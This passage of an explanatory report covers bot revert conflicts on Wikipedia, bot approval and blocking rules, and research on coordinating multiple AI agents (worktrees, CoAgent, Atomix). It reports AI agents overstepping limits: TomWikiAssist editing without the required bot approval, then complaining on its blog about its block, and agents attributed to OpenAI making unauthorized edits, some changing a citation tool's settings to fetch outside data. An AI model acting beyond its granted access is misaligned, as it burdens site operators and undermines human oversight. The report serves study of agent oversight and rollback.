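| Period | 2001–2010 | 2001–2016 |
| Language editions | 13 | 7 |
| Evidence of conflict | Reverts between two bots, across all articles | Repeated reverts on one article, the time between them, edit summaries and reading of cases |
| Main finding | 46% of English pairs reverted each other | 93.9% of reverts got no revert in return on the same article |
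| Conclusion | Bots often undo each other, sometimes for years | At most 4% of the reverts were conflict, and probably about 0.5% |

The 46% and 93.9% figures are compatible. Two bots that fix redirects will each correct the other's work somewhere among millions of pages, so they count as a pair that reverts in both directions, even if neither bot ever reverts the other twice on the same page.

Geiger and Halfaker found 561,936 reverts between bots in articles. They classified them by matching more than 60 text patterns against the short summaries that bots leave with each edit, and checked random samples by hand. On English Wikipedia, about 45% of the reverts fixed redirects and 49% tidied links between language editions. Their 4% upper limit includes identified fights, edits labelled as reverts and everything they couldn't classify. Their 0.5% figure includes only cases in which two bots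 reverted each other more than once on the same page, with less than 180 days between edit and revert. That left 3,007 reverts in 15 years.

Geiger and Halfaker have the better case on whether the reverts were conflict, because they checked what the edits did. Their estimate has weaknesses, though. The summaries describe what a developer meant the bot to do, which may differ from what it did. They traced 1,732 reverts in the narrower group to known fights, and 1,722 of those were on English Wikipedia, probably because the two researchers could read the discussions there. Both were long-standing Wikipedia contributors, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site. Their experience helped them interpret the cases, but it may also have made them sympathetic to Wikipedia's way of governing bots.

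Tsvetkova and colleagues had themselves noticed that most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between languages. Wikidata took over those links in 2013, and they believed the conflict had ended as a result. The changeover itself looked like a large conflict between bots. In March 2013, a bot called Addbot removed 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days because Wikidata had made the old links redundant. Its owner had applied for permission, and members of Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group had approved the job within two days.

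Anyone who monitors AI agents by counting how often they undo each other could make the same mistake. A better warning sign is the same two agents repeatedly reverting each other on the same item.

### When two bots really do loop

Bots can still get stuck reverting each other. FrescoBot shortened links that repeated a word, and Mathbot, which kept lists of mathematicians up to date, wrote its links in the longer form. FrescoBot shortened a link every month or two, and Mathbot's next daily update lengthened it again. The two bots made 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012 before someone raised the problem on a discussion page and a developer fixed it.

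Call the short form a and the long form b. FrescoBot, F, and Mathbot, M, act as follows:

F(a) = a, F(b) = a
M(a) = b, M(b) = b

Whatever form the link takes, one of the bots will change it, so the loop can't end by itself. Xqbot and DarknessBot never had this problem because both set the same redirect for any given article title. They changed it again only when a person renamed the article.

Revert loops can also come from a bug or an outdated instruction. In July 2016 CyberBot II, which added archive links to references whose web pages had disappeared, began removing parts of the references instead. AnomieBOT, which repaired broken references, put the missing parts back. The bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on one article. CyberBot II's edit summaries still described the damage as a rescued source. Several editors complained, and the developer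 quickly switched CyberBot II off, fixed the bug and restarted the bot.

Stopping CyberBot II ended the loop and let AnomieBOT complete its repairs. Stopping AnomieBOT instead would have ended the loop just as quickly but left the references broken.

In August 2009 editors decided to rename a category of video games. An administrator instructed Cydebot to move the pages but forgot to update the redirect that RussBot followed, so RussBot moved them back and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's developer noticed and removed the redirect. Neither bot's code was wrong, so testing each bot separately would not have found the problem.

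A daily limit on reverts would have caught only one of these loops for certain. English Wikipedia generally forbids an editor to revert the same page more than three times in 24 hours. CyberBot II and AnomieBOT each exceeded that limit on their worst page, with about five reverts a day, but FrescoBot and Mathbot together made fewer than two a month. Catching slow loops requires counting over months. For example, a rule could require a bot to ask a person before it makes the same change to the same line for the third time.

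The software can then stop the loop, but someone still has to decide which version should stay. Mathbot also linked to redirects and to pages that only list several meanings of a word, and other bots kept correcting those links. Its developer found the links useful, but other editors thought they broke the guidelines. After two months and 17,500 words of discussion, they agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in the public lists and keep separate lists for the mathematics editors.

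### Who may run a bot, and who may revert it

English Wikipedia requires approval before a bot edits articles. Its Bot Approvals Group, which has existed in some form since 2004, reviews each task separately, so a bot approved to fix links isn't allowed to rewrite text. Addbot's 2013 job, for example, was the 32nd task its owner had applied for. Owners have to answer complaints, and the group can withdraw approval if they don't.

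Under Wikipedia's bot policy, most bots have to edit slowly enough for people to review their work, usually at no more than 20 edits a minute without special permission. Even at that speed, a faulty bot that nobody notices for three hours can spoil 3,600 pages. Jobs that can wait, such as renaming categories, should go more slowly than urgent ones, such as removing vandalism.

Any administrator can stop a faulty bot by temporarily blocking its account. English Wikipedia had about 1,250 administrators in 2017, so one can often step in while the bot's owner is asleep. Blocking prevents further damage but doesn't undo the edits the bot has already made. Geiger and Halfaker found one group of reverts that, according to their edit summaries, removed a mass of unnecessary notices left by a blocked bot.

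Rollback is a restricted right too. Administrators have it, and other editors can apply for it. Users who misuse it can lose the tool or their right to edit. The restriction makes sense because rollback takes one click and shows no preview. Similarly, an agent that can edit a shared page doesn't necessarily need permission to roll back others' edits to it.

### AI agents on Wikipedia

An AI agent called TomWikiAssist, run by Covexent's chief technology officer, Bryan Jacobs, began editing English Wikipedia in early 2026. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that the agent chose its own topics, wrote new articles and disclosed on its user page that it used AI. Editors accepted some of its changes before one of its articles raised suspicion around 6 March. The agent then admitted that it hadn't applied for bot approval, and an administrator blocked it.

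The agent complained on its blog about being banned from Wikipedia. According to tportal's *Izbacili chatbota iz Wikipedije, ovaj počeo prigovarati na blogu*, Jacobs said he had probably suggested the posts about the ban, so they are weak evidence of what the agent would have done on its own. One editor had also tried to stop the agent with text meant to trigger the model's safety mechanisms. A block is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how the model responds to such text.

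The block came before English Wikipedia's general rule on AI writing. The agent complained on 12 March, and editors approved the rule on 20 March by 40 votes to 2, according to Ta Nea's *«Με ανέκριναν!» Κραυγή διαμαρτυρίας από AI agent γιατί το απέκλεισαν* (2026). The rule bans using language models to write or rewrite articles, but editors may still use them to suggest basic corrections to their own text and to translate articles from a language they know well enough to check the translation. German Wikipedia had already limited AI use in February.

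Text a person pastes in from a chatbot is harder to remove in bulk, because it appears under that person's name among their own edits. In IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*, Ellia Lebleu, a volunteer who helped found a project to find such text, cites estimates from the detection company Pangram. It flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15–16% in early 2026. Lebleu says the fall may be due to the new rules or to AI text becoming harder to detect.

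In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found edits it believed came from OpenAI's agents. Nearly all were tests in "sandbox" areas that ordinary readers don't see, according to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026). A few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently so the agents could use it to fetch data from other sites. Nobody had requested the approval that bots need. OpenAI told Reuters that it was working with the foundation to analyse the activity (*OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May*, 2026).

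The edits were few and could have been easy to revert, but the Wikimedia Foundation first had to find out whose they were. Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* quotes the foundation's concern about the "difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". Wikipedia's history shows which account made an edit, and a mass-rollback script works from that account's list of edits. If agents use accounts that don't identify them, or several accounts each, someone has to assemble the list by hand.

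### Using these methods elsewhere

Many company systems lack the records these tools need. A customer database may keep only the current value of each field, so an undo has no earlier version to restore. The company can keep old versions and give each agent its own account, but storing every version costs money, and privacy rules may require the company to delete some of them.

Wikipedia also has many people who notice errors and a public place to argue about them. Several editors reported CyberBot II within days, but nobody dealt with Mathbot's harmless long links for more than two years. If only agents read a company table, there may be nobody to notice either kind of fault. But a company can name one person to decide disputes, and that person could settle one in minutes instead of the two months it took with Mathbot.

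Reverting edits one at a time also works well on Wikipedia because most pages don't depend closely on each other, so an error in one article, such as a wrong population, rarely makes another article wrong. In a company's database, a wrong price can spread to quotes and orders, and tools like undo and EditGroups would leave those unchanged.

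## How can agents be set up so that one rollback spares the others?

A wrong price can spread to quotes and orders because other agents can read it as soon as someone writes it. Teams can limit the damage by deciding beforehand when each agent works, what it may change, and when its changes become visible or final. Each way of arranging the work keeps rollback cheap up to a certain moment:

| Arrangement | Rollback is cheap until | Cost of a rollback before then |
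|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | The next agent starts | Restoring the snapshot from before the agent started |
| Separate files for each agent | Another agent reads the files | Restoring those files |
| A private copy for each agent | Someone merges the copy | Deleting the copy |
| Delayed effects | The system releases them | Dropping the waiting effects, and compensating for any that have already happened |

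### One agent at a time

If agents take turns, and someone accepts or rejects each agent's work before the next one starts, no agent builds on work that might still be rejected. In database terms, this is a strict schedule. A restore can still erase edits that a person makes to a shared file, such as a price sheet, during an agent's turn. If the team finds the first agent's mistake after the third has finished, restoring the snapshot taken before the first agent started erases all three agents' work.

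Taking turns is also slow. In Lyu and colleagues' canary case, one agent repaired faulty services and another copied one of them. This took 50.2 seconds when the agents worked one after the other and 31.8 seconds when they worked at the same time. Mraz and colleagues found that uncoordinated agents were up to 2.4 times as fast on the easiest of four coding tasks, where later agents repaired earlier errors. But that task's instructions already included all the important dependencies.

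Locks let agents take turns on single items instead of whole tasks, but agents handle locks badly. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin describes an experiment at Cursor in which agents claimed tasks in a shared file and locked it so that no two would claim the same one. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Some held locks too long or forgot to release them, and others updated the file without taking the lock. Cursor then let agents read freely and rejected a write if the data had changed since the agent read it. This was more robust, but with no agent in charge, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

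### Separate files

In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of people who run several coding agents at once, 11 of the 14 participants split tasks so that agents would not touch each other's output. Undoing one agent's changes then means restoring only that agent's files.

Giving each agent its own files requires knowing in advance which files each task needs. Mraz and colleagues' plan for a Django task gave three agents separate parts of the program, but two of them changed the same test file. After the merge, one agent's test setup had replaced the other's, and the tests still passed. Restoring that file to undo one agent's changes would have removed the other's too.

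Giving agents separate files also doesn't stop them from reading each other's work. In the canary case, one agent changed only existing services and the other only created a new one, so they never wrote to the same service. The canary still got the faulty version, because its agent had read that version before the other agent replaced it.

### A private copy for each agent

Git's worktree feature gives an agent its own folder and its own branch of the same repository. Nobody else sees the agent's edits until someone merges the branch. If the agent goes wrong before then, the team can delete the folder and branch without anyone else losing work.

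Separate worktrees protect people as well as other agents. The blog post *Two Writers, One Working Tree* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a programmer who is halfway through renaming a function when the agent changes the file, and a test then fails in a file the programmer never opened. The coding assistant *KISS Sorcar* (2026) avoids such conflicts by creating a worktree for every task and leaving the user's folder untouched. When it merges, it replays only the agent's changes and leaves out its snapshot of the user's uncommitted edits.

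Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, compared worktrees with separate files in one shared folder, where a managing agent told the others which files to edit. These are the average scores, in percent, with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Task | One agent | Shared folder, separate files | A worktree each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python libraries | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
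| Reproducing research papers | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |

On the research papers, agents in a shared folder did worse than a single agent, probably because the papers came with no file structure for the manager to divide. Agents with worktrees did best on both tasks but were expensive. On the Python libraries, four agents with worktrees cost about four times as much as one agent and took more than twice as long, partly because merging and testing happened one branch at a time. Eight agents did worse than four. The study measured the quality of the finished work and didn't test rollbacks.

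Once someone merges a branch, all the problems of undoing shared work return. Suppose Agent A's branch contains a mistake. The team merges it at noon, and Agent B makes its private copy at one o'clock, with the mistake included. If the team reverts Agent A's work at two and merges Agent B's branch at three, Git leaves out the mistake but keeps any new code that relies on it. As with the tax function and the invoice page, the branch can merge without conflicts and still leave the program broken.

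When agents merge often, there is less time to roll back a change before other work builds on it. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes a later system in which hundreds of agents worked on their own copies and made up to about 1,000 commits an hour. At that rate, a mistake that went unnoticed for an hour could have 1,000 commits on top of it. Cursor had tried sending all work through one agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but removed that agent because it became a bottleneck. Cursor decided to accept a small, steady rate of errors and suggests having an agent clean up a separate branch before each release.

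*Claim Plane* (2026) proposes checking for conflicts before an agent writes anything. Each agent declares what it plans to change, and software compares that plan with other agents' claims. This could catch two incompatible plans before either agent has spent hours on them, but only if the declarations are accurate.

### What a private copy leaves shared

A worktree separates files but not running programs. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that agents in different worktrees still share databases and outside services unless someone separates those too. If an agent's tests add 50 customer records to a shared database, deleting the agent's worktree doesn't remove them.

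A permission given to one agent can also extend to others. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code blocks an agent in a worktree from editing the main folder. But if a user tells Claude Code to stop asking before running a certain command, that approval usually applies in every worktree of the repository, including those of agents the user wasn't thinking about.

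A team can give each agent its own test database. Mraz and colleagues want outside systems to offer private versions of their data that take few resources to create, and to reveal conflicts when those versions are merged. They also propose that each task carry an identifier into every system it touches. A rollback could then remove one task's writes, along with the work of any tasks that read them, and leave the rest alone. Agents still can't copy and merge a live cluster or a third-party service.

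Copying the agent itself has similar limits. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval and authorizes payment to one supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to compare another supplier. The restored agent may ask for approval again, or buy a second laptop. The paper proposes keeping a record of past approvals and payments that the agent can't edit. Before any restore or merge, an algorithm uses the record to work out every safe way to continue, or to prove that there is none. Zheng, Song and colleagues support this method with computer-checked proofs and small tests, not a trial in a real workplace.

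### How CoAgent keeps agents in order

CoAgent, Lyu and colleagues' system, is for places where changes take effect immediately. It tries to produce the same result as if the agents had worked one after another, while letting them work at the same time:

1. When the agents start, CoAgent gives each a number, which fixes the order in which their work should appear to have happened.
2. When an agent reads something, it sees changes by lower-numbered agents and none by higher-numbered ones. CoAgent may use a saved copy or a recorded result for this. If neither will do, it temporarily undoes the higher-numbered agents' changes.
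3. A change takes effect at once. If a lower-numbered agent's change arrives late, CoAgent undoes any higher-numbered agents' changes to the same item, applies the late one and puts the others back.
4. If an agent changes something that a higher-numbered agent has already read, CoAgent sends that agent the new value. The agent then decides whether to keep its work, correct part of it or withdraw it.

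Changes that can't be undone, such as emails, wait until all lower-numbered agents have committed.

Suppose a lamp costs 100. Agent 1 is supposed to raise the price by 10% before Agent 2 adds 20, which would make it 130. If Agent 2 acts first, the price becomes 120, and a 10% rise would make it 132. CoAgent instead undoes the 20, applies the 10% to get 110 and adds the 20 again. If both agents had set fixed prices, CoAgent would keep Agent 2's, even if Agent 1's arrived later.

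### Why the order matters

Lyu and colleagues show that if every agent is told about every change and repairs its own work, the repairs can go on forever. Suppose Agent 1 has to set the travel budget to half the advertising budget, while Agent 2 has to set the advertising budget to half the travel budget. If both budgets start at 64 and the agents act at the same time, each round of repairs halves both budgets and makes another round necessary.

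| Round | Travel budget | Advertising budget |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 64 | 64 |
| Both agents halve what they read | 32 | 32 |
| Each hears of the other's change and corrects its own | 16 | 16 |
| Each hears of that correction and corrects again | 8 | 8 |

Every correction makes the other agent's work out of date, which can't be fixed without using up more of the budgets. This is livelock, in which agents keep working without finishing.

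With a fixed order, notices go only from lower-numbered agents to higher-numbered ones. Agent 1 sets the travel budget to 32 and gets no further notices. Agent 2 is notified that the travel budget is now 32, sets the advertising budget to 16 and stops. They would have reached the same result by taking turns. Any fixed order prevents the loop, even if it isn't the best one.

### The canary case

Lyu and colleagues ran the canary case under each method.

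| Method | Seconds | What happened to the canary agent | Canary's final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 31.8 | It used the faulty version it had read | Faulty |
| Locking | 53.1 | After a deadlock, it had to start again | Correct |
| Abort and retry | 63.7 | It finished, failed a final check and started again | Correct |
| CoAgent | 32.8 | It received a notice and changed one setting | Correct |

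Under locking, each agent waited for an item the other had locked. The system aborted the canary agent, which then had to wait for the other agent to finish its repair. Under abort and retry, the canary agent had listed everything in the cluster at the start, so the other agent's repairs made its reads out of date, and the canary agent lost about 32 seconds of work.

With CoAgent, the repair agent came first in the order. When the repair agent replaced the faulty version, 15.7 seconds into the run, CoAgent notified the canary agent. The canary agent read the version again and saw that only the canary's version was wrong. It corrected that version 6.4 seconds after the repair and left the rest of the canary's setup unchanged. If the order had been reversed, the canary agent would have kept the faulty version, and the repair agent would have been notified of the new canary and had to repair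 it too.

### Results on ten workloads

The main experiment used ten pairs of tasks, five from a simulated office and five from live server clusters. Lyu and colleagues took one task of each pair from existing tests and wrote the other to conflict with it. They ran each pair ten times per method with DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, and checked whether the result matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

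| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | Tokens compared with taking turns | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5 times | about the same | Only 13% of trials passed |
| Locking | 1.04 times | substantially more | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Abort and retry | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | 0.95 aborts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | Correctness about 5% below taking turns |

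That 5% is five trials out of 100 in which an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered. A stronger model might make fewer of these errors, though Lyu and colleagues didn't test one on these pairs. Because the trials used only pairs of agents, the results don't show how well CoAgent works when an agent receives notices from twenty others.

Retries in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* added almost no overhead, probably because each one discarded so little work. In that study, an agent read some data, generated one output and wrote it, so a retry repeated a single step, whereas Lyu and colleagues' retries repeated everything the agent had done. Checking for conflicts after each step would therefore probably make the overhead of retries much lower. Locking had the high overhead in *Verified Detection*, at up to 1.6 times the usual cost with GPT-4o and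 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What CoAgent assumes

CoAgent's guarantee depends on every agent being able to complete its task correctly on its own. It covers errors caused by agents interfering with each other, but not an agent's own mistakes. In the price sheet example, if Agent A came before Agent B and corrected its wrong price before committing, CoAgent would notify Agent B, which could rewrite the quote. The email would still be waiting, so the customer would never see the wrong amount. But if Agent A committed without noticing the mistake, CoAgent would release the email. It would also delete the data it had saved for undoing Agent A's changes, because changes can't be undone after commit.

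Every change also has to go through registered tools that declare what they read and write. Edits that people type into the sheet bypass these tools, so if a buyer corrects the price after Agent B has read it, CoAgent can't notify Agent B. CoAgent could also erase the buyer's correction if it later undoes an agent's earlier change to the same cell, because its undo scripts restore the state before that change.

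Declarations are necessary because outside observation can miss most of what agents read. According to Lyu and colleagues, S-Bus, a system that reconstructs agents' reads from their web traffic, could not detect 74% of the reads in a coding test.

Writing such tools by hand for every system would be a lot of work, so CoAgent has a separate agent that builds them. This agent is allowed to inspect the target system but not change it. Starting with no tools, it built 25 over 71 server tasks. Twelve of them make changes, and all 12 have a working undo. Agents using these tools completed 63 of the 71 tasks, compared with 45 for agents that could run any shell command, and took 20% less time. The improvement came from having suitable tools, and the comparison didn't test coordination, but it suggests that restricting agents to declared tools need not make them less capable.

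The fixed order can also cause delays. If the first agent runs for a day, every other agent's emails wait for a day too.

### Separating an action from its permanence

Most agent systems treat an action as final once the tool returns. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) instead groups related actions into a transaction and decides later whether to make their effects permanent.

Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix handles the trip in four steps:

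1. The agent calls its tools. The bookings go through at once, because the agent can cancel them. Atomix holds back the email and tells the agent that it is in a queue.
2. When the agent has finished, Atomix closes the list of what the transaction read and changed.
3. Atomix waits until no earlier transaction that uses the same bookings can still change them. Transactions on other bookings don't have to wait.
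4. If all is well, Atomix sends the email and accepts the bookings as final. If the flight has failed, it discards the email and cancels the other bookings, as a saga would.

If an earlier transaction changes something the agent has read, Atomix aborts the agent's transaction and retries it, so the agent doesn't commit work based on outdated data.

The clearest benefit is with emails. For each method, Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 tasks that had to be cancelled, for reasons such as a failed tool or outdated data, and counted the emails that went out anyway.

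| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool wrongly labelled | 300 |

All the methods sent every email they should have sent. Two other methods that hold emails back did as well as Atomix, but one needed 30 lines of code per tool and the other 50, compared with 17 for Atomix.

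In another experiment, four agents tried to cancel the same orders or change their delivery addresses. Atomix committed no conflicting changes in 100 runs. Locking each tool call allowed about five conflicts per run, almost as many as having no protection, because agents released the lock between reading an order and changing it. Locking the whole task also prevented conflicts, but it made agents wait even when they were working on different orders.

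Atomix was less impressive at recovering from failed tools. When Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail, Atomix cleanly completed 57% of 30 customer service tasks. Replaying from a checkpoint completed 53%, which is not meaningfully different, and the other methods completed 0–7%. In a test that combined failures, conflicts and emails, three older methods did about as well as Atomix, although each involved more waiting, more rejected work or more code.

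Atomix also has gaps. Other people can see a booking before the transaction commits, so the saga's problem with the hotel's last room remains. If a transaction has to send two emails and the second fails, the first can't be recalled. The prototype runs as a single program on one machine, and it doesn't protect actions that bypass Atomix.

Its protection also depends on correct labels. In tests with deliberate errors, labels that left out some of the items a tool affects led to 66 conflicts in 200 cases.

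Atomix also doesn't check whether an action makes sense, so, like CoAgent, it would let Agent A's wrong price through and release the email with the quote of 240. A team can add its own check before each commit, such as comparing prices with the supplier's list, but that would stop this mistake only if someone thought to write the check beforehand.
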